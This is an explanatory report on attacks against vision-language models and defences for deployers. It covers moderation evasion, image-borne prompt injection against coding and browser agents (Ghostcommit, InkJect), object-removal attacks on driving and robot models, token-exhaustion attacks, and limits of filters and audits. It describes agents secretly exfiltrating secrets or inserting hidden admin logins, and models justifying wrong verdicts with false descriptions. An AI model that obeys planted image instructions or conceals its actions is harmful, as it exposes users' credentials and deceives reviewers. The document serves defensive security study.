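Moderation is a good target for an attacker, who controls every pixel of the upload and can see whether the post appears. Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on UnsafeBench, a set of test images for moderation. The attack cut GPT-5.5's detection rate for unsafe images from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%.

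Out of 1,000 unsafe uploads, GPT-5.5 would therefore miss about 237 without an attack and 909 with one. Claude Opus 4.8 would miss about 343 without an attack and 990 with one. Neither model would be adequate as a platform's only moderator, even without an attack.

The models also supported their wrong verdicts with descriptions of harmless scenes. For instance, they described violent pictures as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen. An employee who checks only the written explanations would find nothing odd.

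The alteration is faint, so people who see the published picture can still recognize the violence and report it. The picture stays up until someone does, which could take a long time in a private group whose members all want the material. The test counted only unsafe images that passed as safe. An attacker might also want a harmless picture to be flagged as unsafe so that a rival's account is suspended, but would then have to persuade the rival to post it.

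### Assistants that read code, files and screens

A moderation model only returns a verdict, whereas an agent can open files, write code and use the accounts its owner has signed into. Against an agent, an image is most useful to an attacker when it carries instructions. The attacker doesn't need to upload the image to the model and can simply leave it where the agent will look.

Shared software projects are one such place. Strangers can propose changes to them through pull requests, which maintainers review before accepting. In July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed an attack called Ghostcommit that exploits this process, according to *AI Security Incident Case* by the security company NSFOCUS. The attack can expose everything in a project's .env file, where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys. NSFOCUS classifies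 the case as an incident, but the researchers staged the attack themselves.

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a pull request that added an ordinary-looking PNG and a file called AGENTS.md, which coding assistants treat as standing guidance for the project. The file directed the assistant to the image, which contained the malicious instructions. A human reviewer would probably read the code and skip the image. Later, when a developer asked the assistant for unrelated work, it read the image, opened sensitive files and wrote their contents into the source code in disguised form. Anyone who could see the code and knew how the contents were disguised could then recover the secrets.

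The coding tool made more difference than the model. Cursor and Antigravity leaked the secrets when running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, the same model refused the same instructions, explaining that leaking secrets would be wrong. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried. The tool controls which files are loaded, how much they are trusted and what rules the model is given, so a deployer can't predict how a model will behave in a given product from its name. Malwarebytes reports no success rates, so it is unclear how consistently the vulnerable tools leaked secrets or Claude Code refused.

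The security company DeepKeep announced a similar attack, InkJect, in the same month. In *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, Davison (2026) explains that the attacker places an image in a public code repository, and the model retrieves it when a developer asks for a feature that refers to that repository. In one test, the developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model also added, without mentioning it, a member login system with administrator credentials that would have given the attacker full access.

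Ghostcommit steals existing secrets, while InkJect plants a weakness for later use. InkJect's damage may be harder to notice because the requested page works and no data leaves the developer's computer at the time. A careful review of the new code could reveal the login system, but developers who use these assistants to save time may not review every file.

DeepKeep hid the instructions with white text on a white background, among other methods. It also found that skewed text got past security scanners that use optical character recognition (OCR) to extract words from images, while the model could still read it. A scanner therefore protects a product only if it reads at least as well as the model does, and models tend to get better at reading with each version.

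Yossi Altevet, DeepKeep's chief technology officer, says the models would have flagged and refused the same instructions if submitted as text. This is the company's most important claim, because it would mean that defences built for text don't protect against instructions in images. It is plausible, but Claude Code's refusals in the Ghostcommit tests show that the gap isn't universal. DeepKeep says GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were susceptible, with varying success rates. Its announcement doesn't include the rates, and the company sells protection against such attacks. DeepKeep disclosed its findings to OpenAI and Anthropic.

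With browser agents, anyone who can put content on a web page is a possible attacker. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison quotes a warning from the security team at Brave, which makes its own browser. Brave found that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, could read instructions in a screenshot that were invisible to the user. Brave warns that if the user is signed in to a bank or an email provider, just asking the browser to summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data.

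Models do not always obey the hidden instructions they read. In the web-page tests by Zhao, Ji and colleagues, agents took a harmful action in only about 4% of cases, but a low rate may be enough for an attacker whose page reaches thousands of visitors. The damage also depends on what the software lets the model do without asking, as it did in the theft of calendar entries through Gemini CLI.

### Medical images

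Hospitals are harder for an outsider to attack, because most of their images come from their own scanners. An attacker would have to alter a scan on its way to the model or place a manipulated file in the patient's record. A dishonest employee, or someone who had already broken into the hospital's network, could do either. Services that accept photographs directly from patients are more exposed, but the person who sends the image is usually the one a wrong answer would harm.

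Prompt injection is a natural worry in medicine because medical images often contain text. A scan may show the patient's name, the date, the side of the body and measurements, so a useful model has to read words in the picture, and another line of small print may not look out of place. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) introduced the subject to cancer medicine. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, extends it to surgery.

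If a hospital uses a model as a second reader, a radiologist may still find a tumour that the model overlooks because of a planted instruction. A surgeon who consults a model during an operation has less time to question its advice. In both settings, the model is most dangerous when staff rely on it to decide which images to skip.

### Vehicles and robot arms

The success rates of attacks that produce misleading captions are a poor guide to attacks on machines that move. An attack that makes a model describe sheep instead of a motorboat replaces the whole scene, and a driving system that receives a nonsensical scene may report an error. To cause a wrong movement, the attacker has to change one object and keep the rest of the scene believable.

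*ADVEDM* (2025) describes an attack designed to make a model misread an image in a way that leads to a harmful decision. In one example, a car is approaching a green light with a truck ahead. An older attack made the model describe the scene as a plate of fruit with a cat nearby, so it could not make a driving decision. Under the new attack, the model still recognised the green light but missed the truck, and its output was that the car could safely accelerate. A second version of the attack adds an object, and it made the model detect a nonexistent pedestrian at the crossing and brake.

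To remove an object, the attack first finds the image patches whose vectors best match the object's name. It then changes the pixels so that the encoder represents those patches as if they were blank, while penalising any change in how it represents the rest of the picture. The older attacks, which lacked this penalty, made open models leave a chosen object out of a description up to 85% of the time, but preserved less than a fifth of the other objects. In the driving tests, where success required a valid but wrong decision, their success rate averaged only 14% to 20%.

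| Test | Object removed | Object added |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photos, five open models | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Road scenes from Dolphins, four open models | 74.5% | 71.5% |
| Road scenes from DriveLM, four open models | 80.8% | 76.3% |
| Robot arm, four open models | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| Everyday photos, three commercial models | 57.7% | about 40% |

The robot test used 100 photographs of objects on a desk, and the researchers connected the models to a real arm to show the results. One instruction was to place a toy person on a triangle. When the attack removed the triangle, the model waited for further instructions. When the attack added a cup, the model decided to put the toy into a cup that wasn't there.

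In the tests on open models, the attacker had a copy of the vision encoder, which is realistic for systems that use a public encoder unchanged. For the commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, the researchers computed the images on four public encoders instead. Removing an object worked on 58%, 55% and 60% of images respectively, and on average the models still mentioned 70% of the other objects. Adding an object was harder, with a success rate roughly 30 percentage points lower than on the open models, which gives the figure of about 40% in the table.

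This commercial test used only 100 photographs, so each rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the small differences between the three models mean little. The photographs were of everyday subjects rather than road scenes, and the models were asked for descriptions rather than decisions. The test is good evidence that an attacker can make a closed model miss a single object in a picture, but only indirect evidence about a car or robot that uses such a model.

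The attacker also needs access to the image after the camera takes it. *ADVEDM* mentions intercepting network traffic as one way to get it, and leaves physical methods, such as a printed patch that the camera would photograph, to future work. Someone who can rewrite a vehicle's camera feed can probably interfere with it in simpler ways, such as by replacing it entirely. The faint alteration would mainly help the attacker avoid detection by someone reviewing the footage.

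### Longer answers and larger bills

An image can also cause harm without changing what the model reports. A model normally stops answering when it generates a special end marker. In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered images so that the model kept generating text. The deployer usually pays for the extra tokens, and the extra computation can slow the service for other users.

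The attack combines two methods. The first exploits a pattern in where models tend to stop: the end marker is much more likely after punctuation than after an adjective, for example. The attack reduces the average

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N) / N,

where N is the number of tokens in the answer, p is the probability of stopping at each step and w is a weight that is larger after the kinds of words that usually precede the end. Suppose the probability of stopping is 0.3 after a full stop and 0.001 after an adjective. Halving the first keeps far more answers going than halving the second, so the weights direct the attack's effort to the places where it matters.

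The second method pushes the model into repeating itself. Fu and colleagues observed that when a model is stuck in a loop, its internal vectors become shorter and vary less. They searched for images that keep these vectors short, which makes the model more likely to loop until something external stops it.

Without a tight limit on answer length, the altered images made the model produce up to 367 times as many tokens as the originals did. When a limit applied, the attack consistently made the model reach it. If a normal answer is 100 tokens and the product cuts answers off at 1,000, the operator would pay for ten times the normal length.

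The attack assumes white-box access, and the tests include Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. Fu and colleagues also tested transfer to other models and consider the threat practical. Still, the extreme figure doesn't show how much an attacker could raise a deployer's bill for GPT or Gemini. The attack has to influence when the language model stops generating, so it is more like a jailbreak than a misleading caption, and image jailbreaks have transferred poorly between models.

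A user who can type a question can run up costs more easily by asking for a very long answer. An altered image matters more in products that use a fixed question and accept only a picture, such as a receipt reader. One customer's repeated uploads to such a product could cost the deployer many times what it budgeted for them, and each would look like an ordinary receipt.

### Have such attacks happened outside tests?

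Researchers or security companies staged all the image attacks described here, including those on commercial products, and none is a confirmed incident with a real victim. However, real attackers have started to target AI agents with hidden text, and there is now a good count of these attempts for one large site.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from readers but passes on to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the agents that project maintainers use to sort bug reports, review changes or run tests. One in five attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the project first.

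One of the attacks targeted Google's Gemini CLI project in July 2026. A bug report about a crash contained a hidden comment with instructions for the project's AI agent to encode an access token, so that GitHub's automatic masking of secrets would not recognise it, and copy it to a place where a later step might publish it. A maintainer who opened the report on the website would have seen only the description of the crash.

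Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models in a safe setting. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no model carried out any after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Attempts on GitHub are rare, and many would fail, but a single successful attack on an agent with access to a project's secrets can do serious damage.

This count can't be extended to images, because the search looked for hidden text and would have missed an instruction in a PNG like the one in Ghostcommit. The attackers it found have the motive and knowledge to use images, but they may have had little reason to do so while hidden comments were available and easier to write. If projects start to remove hidden comments routinely, images may become more attractive to attackers.

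The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that none has occurred. A successful attack on moderation leaves only a "safe" verdict in the records, which looks the same as an ordinary classification error. A stolen password is easier to notice once someone uses it, but the owner may never trace the theft to an image that an assistant read weeks earlier.

### How much of the harm comes from secrecy?

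Most of this harm comes from weaknesses that image-reading models share, whether open or closed. O-Attack misled open and closed commercial models at similar rates. Ghostcommit and InkJect depend on a model reading instructions in an image and following them. Coding assistants would still do this if Anthropic and OpenAI published their vision encoders.

Keeping a model closed reduces some of the harm. In *ADVEDM*, attacks that tried to remove an object succeeded 76.8% of the time when the attacker had the model's own encoder and 57.7% of the time on closed models, even though the attacks on closed models could change pixels by twice as much. The two tests used different models, so the gap is only a rough measure of the protection. The protection is probably greater against attacks that try to raise a model's running costs, because they need to control how the language model behaves.

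The image-scaling attack is the clearest case of secrecy contributing directly to harm, because it works only if the user can't see the picture the model receives. In other cases, secrecy mainly affects the deployer, who finds it harder to foresee an attack, explain it afterwards and decide who should pay for it.

A deployer that wants to know the worst an altered image could do can use an open model's weights to search for that image directly. If the model is closed, the deployer has to test it with images computed on other models. The result then depends on the attack method, as the gap between M-Attack and O-Attack shows, so a low success rate doesn't rule out a better attack.

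Mistakes are hard to diagnose for a similar reason. Suppose an online marketplace's moderation system approves a violent photograph. The uploader may have altered it, the resizing may have removed the decisive detail, the vendor may have changed a filter that week, or the model may have made an ordinary mistake, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on a third of the unaltered unsafe images. With an open model, an engineer could inspect the resized picture and rerun the same model, changing one step at a time. A customer of a closed service can resend the photograph, but a different answer might be due to chance or an update, and the same answer wouldn't reveal the cause.

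Responsibility depends on where the fault lies. In a case like Ghostcommit, the victim could blame the stranger who planted the picture, the maintainers who accepted it, the company that made the coding tool or the vendor of the model. The researchers could narrow this down by running the same model in different tools and comparing the results. A deployer can't make the same comparison inside a closed vision pipeline, because it can't replace the encoder or the resizing step while leaving everything else unchanged. Only the vendor can find a fault there, and the vendor may be the one that would have to pay for it.

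## What can a deployer do without seeing inside?

A deployer can't repair a closed model's vision, but it can filter an image before sending it, check the model's answer against another system, and restrict what the product does next. Safer resizing deals with image-scaling attacks. An adversarial perturbation covers the whole picture, so the deployer needs a filter that destroys it but leaves the content readable.

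### Recompression and blurring

The simplest filter is to save the picture again as a JPEG. JPEG compression describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each one, usually more heavily for the fine patterns. This rounding can erase a faint perturbation. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood, which blurs the picture slightly. A deployer can also store fewer colours. With 4 bits per colour channel, only 16 levels remain, 17 steps apart, and an attacker with a budget of 16/255, or 16 steps, can still push many values to the next level.

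Jia and colleagues tested their six filters on two older attacks and their own. The table gives each attack's average success rate on six commercial models. ComDefend, like DISCO, is a neural network designed to rebuild the clean picture.

| Filter | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
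| 4-bit colour | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median, 3 × 3 pixels | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

A plain median filter did almost as well as DISCO, which is more complicated. The results depended more on the attack than on which of these two defenses was used. A deployer that had tested DISCO only against M-Attack-V2 would have expected about 30% of altered images to get through, but the newest attack succeeded about twice as often.

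Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a similar pattern on GPT-5. Their attack succeeded on 94% of images without a filter and on 90% to 96% after JPEG compression at three quality settings. Averaging neighbouring pixels cut the rate most, to 56%, and a median filter cut it to 64%. They used only 50 images, so each figure has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. They also counted success by the looser 0.3 rule.

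These filters take milliseconds, but they also remove detail that the model needs. *MissClick* (2026) measured this loss on two open models that find buttons in screenshots, OS-Atlas and UGround. On unaltered screenshots, JPEG compression lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy from 84.2% to 79.3%, but lowered UGround's by less than one percentage point. A deployer therefore has to measure the loss on its own model and images.

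JPEG compression and blurring worked far better in that study, cutting the attack success rate on OS-Atlas from 75% to below 21%. This is probably because the attackers computed their images directly on the target model, and such perturbations can rely on fine detail. A transfer attack has to use structure that many models recognise, and more of that structure survives compression.

### Redrawing the picture

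Purification adds random noise to an image to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. The diffusion model in effect redraws the picture. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the original image's detail.

Purification damages small text most. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) reports that DiffPure, the best-known purifier, stopped nearly all the prompt injections it was tested on but badly distorted words. In one example, a model had to say what to draw in the fourth step of a drawing guide. The correct answer was a nose, but after purification the model answered that one should draw a picture.

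Much of this damage comes from shrinking the image. Many purifiers first reduce it to 256 × 256 pixels, the input size of their diffusion model. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, using questions about text in photographs. Purifying at the reduced size lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. Cutting the full-size image into overlapping tiles and purifying each tile lowered it by 4.0 points.

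Lin and colleagues achieved the smaller loss by purifying each photograph 20 times, having the model answer every version and taking the most common answer. At 1.41 seconds per run, purification takes about 28 seconds per photograph on a high-end graphics processor. A deployer using a closed model would also have to pay for 20 answers. With only four runs, the average loss was 10.8 points.

Purification did better on web-shop pages, where the model had to pick one of five products and the attacker had visibly altered one product's photo. It lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 points and took about a second per run. With purification, the model chose correctly on 87.5% of attacked pages, compared with 40.0% for a JPEG filter that lowered clean-page accuracy by the same amount. However, this test combined the model's numerical scores from several runs, and a closed service may not return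 such scores.

Purifying only part of the page would not have preserved any accuracy. Nearly all the loss came from redrawing the product photos, which were also the part the attacker changed. The same is likely true of a receipt or a contract, where the attacker targets the text that the deployer's product needs to read.

### Attacks designed for the defence

An attacker who knows about a filter can search for a perturbation that survives it by passing the altered picture through the filter at each step before measuring progress. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can calculate each step as if the rounding changed nothing, while still measuring the result with the real filter. Against a purifier that adds random noise, the attacker averages over several runs.

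This is called an adaptive attack. In the web-shop test by Lin and colleagues, it removed most of the protection that JPEG compression had provided. The table shows how often the model chose the right product.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
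| Purifier with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The last row suggests that a deployer can gain considerable protection by giving up a few points of accuracy. But the figures for the adaptive attacker are upper limits, because a better attack might do more damage. They also come from 60 pages and one model.

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) reports the same reversal with another shopping agent. The agent chose the product with the altered photo 93.3% of the time. JPEG compression reduced this to 21.6%, and an attack designed to survive JPEG brought it back to 53.3%.

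The attacker doesn't need to know the exact settings. When Lin and colleagues applied JPEG compression at quality 20 to photographs containing text, the model kept 70.6% accuracy against an attacker who had prepared for qualities between 60 and 95, and 58.5% against one who had prepared for qualities between 10 and 95.

Newer attacks can also withstand filters better, even when they aren't designed to defeat any of them. In tests on four open models, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) found that JPEG compression cut M-Attack's success rate by a third, from 60.7% to 40.8%. The success rate of the paper's own attack fell by only a fifth, from 88.6% to 70.1%.

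A purifier that has resisted every published attack may not have been tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat that particular defense. *CoDefend* (2025) trained a diffusion model specifically to remove perturbations, because ordinary diffusion models removed them unreliably, and it worked on the attacks in the paper. A survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), notes that researchers have broken DiffPure, another diffusion purifier, by calculating gradients through all its denoising steps. The survey found no published adaptive attack that had broken CoDefend, but that is weak evidence that CoDefend would withstand one.

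The attackers in Lin et al. and in Seip and Hein had the model's weights. Someone attacking a closed model would have to develop the attack on surrogate models with the filter in front of them, and would probably be less successful. A filter that reduces accuracy only slightly is still worth using, but a deployer should expect some altered images to get past it.

### Asking a second model

A deployer can also send the picture to two models and accept the answer only if they agree. This helps less when the same images fool both models. Suppose each model misreads 40% of altered images. If their failures are independent, both misread 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the images. If they fail on exactly the same images, both misread 40%, which is no better than using one model.

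For cases in between, let p be the share that each model misreads and ρ the correlation between their failures. The share that fools both is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

| Correlation between failures | Both misread | Only one misreads | Neither misreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 0.77 | 34% | 11% | 54% |
| 1 (full overlap) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The product can catch an attack only when the two models' answers differ, as in the third column. When an image fools both models, they are likely to give the same wrong answer, because the attacker chose what the image should appear to show. The product would then treat that answer as confirmed.

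The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting is a different task from reading images, so the middle row is only an illustration. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if both models are accurate overall. Two of the best models may therefore make a worse pair than their individual scores suggest.

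A second model gives only limited protection against transfer attacks, judging by published success rates. Nie and colleagues reported that the same set of images fooled GPT-5.4 77.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 81.6% of the time. These rates add up to 158.8%, so at least 58.8% of the images must have fooled both models. The share would be 63% if the models failed independently, and it could be as high as 77.2%. Requiring the two models to agree would therefore still let most of these images through.

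The same problem can affect automated peer review. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) altered figures in scientific papers to raise one open model's scores, and the altered figures also raised other models' scores. A journal that used a second model to check the first could easily get another inflated score.

An attack that fools one model may not fool another. *XSPA* (2026) describes an attack that changes only a thin X-shaped set of pixels. On 214 images, it made CLIP choose the attacker's category 82.7% of the time, but a separate captioning model never mentioned that category. A deployer considering a second model should send both models the same altered images and count how many fool both, because this number can't be worked out from each model's own rate unless both rates are very high.

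The second model adds another fee, and some delay unless the calls run in parallel. Comparing the two models' readings also produces false alarms. If each model independently misreads 3% of ordinary receipts, they will disagree on roughly 580 of every 10,000, and someone has to check those.

### Using a separate text reader

A deployer can check a model's reading of a document by running OCR software on the same image. OCR software only extracts text and doesn't follow instructions, so a sentence in the image can't change what it does. The deployer can compare its output with the model's reading of a total or an account number, or search it for suspicious commands.

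Giving a model text extracted by OCR instead of the image can make prompt injection much worse. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tested this with 89 documents that contained unwanted instructions. Models carried out the instructions in 1.1% of cases when they received page images and 41.8% when they received the OCR text. The OCR software made mistakes, but the instructions remained clear enough to follow.

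The low rate for images shouldn't reassure deployers much, because it depended on what the user had allowed. When the user permitted the kind of operation requested on the page, Gemini carried it out every time, whether the page was text or an image. A product that normally acts on what a document says may therefore get little protection from the image format.

Scanning images for commands takes time and can miss some. *SnapGuard* (2026) checks screenshots for web agents in 1.81 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent reading and analysing text. It reads each screenshot twice, once normally and once in a reversed version that can expose concealed words. A multimodal model may do better, at least on the skewed text that has got past some OCR scanners. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), most models found more than 80% of the instructions placed over images.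 Such a scanner can still miss instructions, and it can itself be manipulated by the ones it reads.

OCR also doesn't help when the attack changes objects instead of words. For example, a moderation system can't use OCR to detect that a picture shows violence.

### Limiting what an image can trigger

The most dependable measures take effect after the model responds. Ordinary software can check every action the model requests against fixed rules. This software never processes the image, so an altered picture can't change how it applies the rules. The check works even if the model has completely misread the picture, provided the rules don't rely on anything the model read.

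An expense tool, for instance, needs only a date, a merchant, a currency and an amount from each receipt. The deployer can give the model that reads receipts no access to email, files or the web, and discard any output that doesn't fit those four fields. A hidden instruction to send someone the user's calendar would then have no effect. The same principle would have limited the damage in the Ghostcommit tests, where coding assistants could both read a stranger's picture and open the file containing passwords.

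Such rules can't stop an attack that stays within what the model may do. Seip and Hein changed one product photo on a trusted shopping site by at most 8/255. In a complete test on a mock shop, agents chose that product 83.7% of the time on average, up from 20% without the attack. A list of approved websites would not have helped, because the site was genuine and only one seller was dishonest. A spending limit would cap the loss, but the agent would still buy the wrong product.

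Requiring confirmation gives the user a chance to stop a permitted but unwanted action. The confirmation screen should show the exact recipient, amount and data taken from the request itself, because a misled model may write a reassuring summary. Confirmation works well for an unexpected email to a stranger but less well for the shopping attack, because the user sees a real product and may not know that the agent passed over a better one. People also stop reading confirmations that appear too often, so a deployer should reserve them for payments, messages, deletions and access to private data.

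Human review is a strong defence against adversarial perturbations because they are designed to mislead models. Lin and colleagues asked two people to sort clean and altered product photos into categories. The two people were at least as accurate on the altered photos, which had changes of up to 64/255, four times the usual budget. A reviewer who looks at the original picture will therefore usually see what it shows. If text appears only when the picture is shrunk, the reviewer also needs to see the smaller version.

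The reviewer should look at the image before reading the model's answer, because a misled model's explanation may support its mistake, as happened in the moderation tests. In medicine, a radiologist who reads the scan first is less likely to miss a tumour that the model missed.

A deployer that can't review everything has to choose which cases to review using information the attacker doesn't control. Suppose it reviews every expense claim where the model reads an amount above 500 dollars. If an altered receipt makes the model read 900 dollars as 90, the claim escapes review. Applying the threshold to the amount from the card transaction avoids this. Random checks also help, but mainly against repeated attacks. If staff check a random 2% of images, they have a 2% chance of seeing any single altered image and about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of fifty (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

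### What only the vendor can change

None of these measures makes the model itself see better. The vendor can try to do that by training the vision encoder to resist perturbations. In adversarial training, each step finds the small change that most disturbs the encoder's output and then adjusts the encoder to reduce the disturbance. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues applied this to CLIP in *Robust CLIP* (2024). They trained a new encoder f to minimise the average, over many images x, of

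max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², where no value in δ exceeds ε.

Here f₀ is the original encoder, and the maximum is over all allowed perturbations δ. The new encoder is trained to give an altered image nearly the same vector that the old one gave the clean image, so it can replace the old one without retraining the language model. Open multimodal models with the new encoder resisted attacks much better but lost some accuracy on ordinary images. Training against larger perturbations reduced that accuracy further. The largest perturbation allowed in that training was 4/255, a quarter of what most recent transfer attacks use.

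*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested its own hardening method at 16/255 and reports that it was effective. The test images were computed on five encoders with the method used against Bard in 2023. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried that method on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it produced the attacker's chosen description for only 4% to 7% of images, far fewer than their own attack did. The hardening test counted any wrong description as a successful attack, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Even so, the hardening method's success against the older attack is weak evidence that it resists newer ones. Hardened encoders also share weaknesses with one another, and an attacker can download public ones to use as surrogates.

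Robust training could reduce misreadings for every customer at once, which no deployer can do. Permission limits don't prevent misreadings, but they reduce the damage and can also contain attacks that nobody has invented yet. They matter more than robust training for an agent with access to money or private data. They help much less in content moderation, where the model's verdict is the product, and the deployer depends on human reviewers and the vendor.

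### Questions to ask before buying

A vendor can answer most of these questions without revealing its encoder's design. A useful answer about testing includes the model version, the attack and its measured success rate.

| Question for the vendor | Risk behind it |
|---|---|
| Which filter shrinks our images, and does it use all the original pixels? | Hidden text that appeared after resizing led Gemini CLI to leak calendar entries. |
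| Can your service return the image the model received, or reject any image it would have to shrink? | The user and the model may see different pictures. |
| Do all the platforms that sell this model process images in the same way? | Two Google services counted 258 and 1,806 tokens for the same picture. |
| Which transfer attacks have you tried on this version, and were any less than six months old? | M-Attack succeeded on 29% of images with GPT-5.4, and O-Attack on 77%. |
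| Did your testers design attacks specifically for your defences? | An adaptive attack cut accuracy behind a JPEG filter from 40% to 8%. |
| Have you trained the model to resist altered images, up to what perturbation budget, and what did this cost in accuracy on small print? | Robust training can reduce accuracy, and protection against small changes may not cover larger ones. |
| How often does the model obey instructions in images when it runs inside the tool we are buying? | Claude Sonnet leaked secrets in two coding tools and refused in a third. |
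| Which actions can the product take without confirmation, and can we change that for each action? | A default setting let Gemini CLI send private data without asking. |
| Can we set a firm limit on the length of every answer? | An altered image can make a model keep generating text at the deployer's expense. |
| Will you tell us before you change image processing or input filters? | A change can invalidate security tests even if the model's name stays the same. |
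| If a misread image causes a loss, will you rerun it on the same version and share what the model received? | A deployer can't separate a resizing fault from an attack or an ordinary mistake. |

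## What can an auditor establish through an API alone?

A vendor may answer a deployer's questions accurately, carelessly or not at all. An outside auditor can check the answers, but usually only through the vendor's application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send images and receive replies. With that access, an auditor can prove that the model has a weakness by finding one attack that works, but failed attacks prove only that the images tested didn't work. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave.

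### What 300 clean tests show

If the test images are a random sample of those the product will receive, an auditor who sees no failures in 300 independent tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A model that fails on a share p of such images has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of passing all 300 tests, and that chance is 5% when p is 0.99%. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

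A 1% failure rate would still mean 100 misread receipts a day in a product that handles 10,000. The limit also applies only to images like those in the sample, so a test on printed supermarket receipts supports no conclusion about handwritten ones. Also, 300 photographs of the same ten receipts provide much less information than photographs of 300 different receipts.

The limit does not apply to images that an adversary searches for. Suppose one image in a billion misleads the model. The auditor's 300 random tests have about a 3 in 10 million chance of including one, but an attacker needs only one and can calculate where to look. The auditor also cannot test every altered image. Within a perturbation budget of 16/255, each value in a picture can take up to 33 levels, so a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has up to 33¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ variants, a number with more than 228,000 digits. Adding random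 noise to test pictures is a poor way to find the misleading variants, because random changes mostly cancel out inside the encoder.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a related result for models that misbehave only under a rare condition. If the condition arises in a share ε of test inputs and the auditor runs m tests, the auditor can't determine from the results how risky the model is when mε is around 1 or less. For a condition that arises once in 10,000 inputs, an auditor who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of never encountering it. This limit holds even if the auditor chooses each test based on earlier answers. A developer could also hide the condition behind a cryptographic trapdoor, so that no feasible number of queries would find it, but that would require deliberate deception. In the same mathematical framework, an auditor who can probe the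 model's internals can overcome these limits.

### Searching with and without gradients

An auditor with black-box access can improve on random sampling by computing adversarial images on surrogate models, as attackers do, or by adjusting an image step by step according to the target model's replies. Any success rate the auditor finds is a minimum, because a better search might find more successful attacks. O-Attack, for example, achieved a higher success rate than the earlier M-Attack.

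An auditor with white-box access can compute the gradient for all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 picture with one backward pass through the network. A black-box auditor could estimate the same gradient by changing one value at a time and resending the picture, which takes 150,529 requests including the original. The worked example in OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* uses a price of 4 dollars per million input tokens. At 59 billed tokens for a picture this small, one step of a gradient-based search would cost about 35 dollars for image input alone, and 300 steps would cost about 10,600 dollars.

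Changing one input value slightly almost never changes a written answer, so nearly all of those requests would return nothing useful. This is a bigger obstacle than their cost. Practical black-box methods change many values at once and need far fewer queries, but each query provides less information. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, for example, gained little by querying the target.

Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box attacks, and note that gradient-based attacks dominate research on vision models. These attacks suit images because pixel values can be changed by tiny amounts, whereas words can only be replaced with other words.

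An auditor with white-box access can also attack the model's internal vectors, altering the visual tokens directly to find the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. This is a harder test for the language model than altering pixels, because many of the altered vectors could not come from any picture within the budget. Casper and colleagues cite several studies of vision models in which resistance to such attacks went together with resistance to altered pixels.

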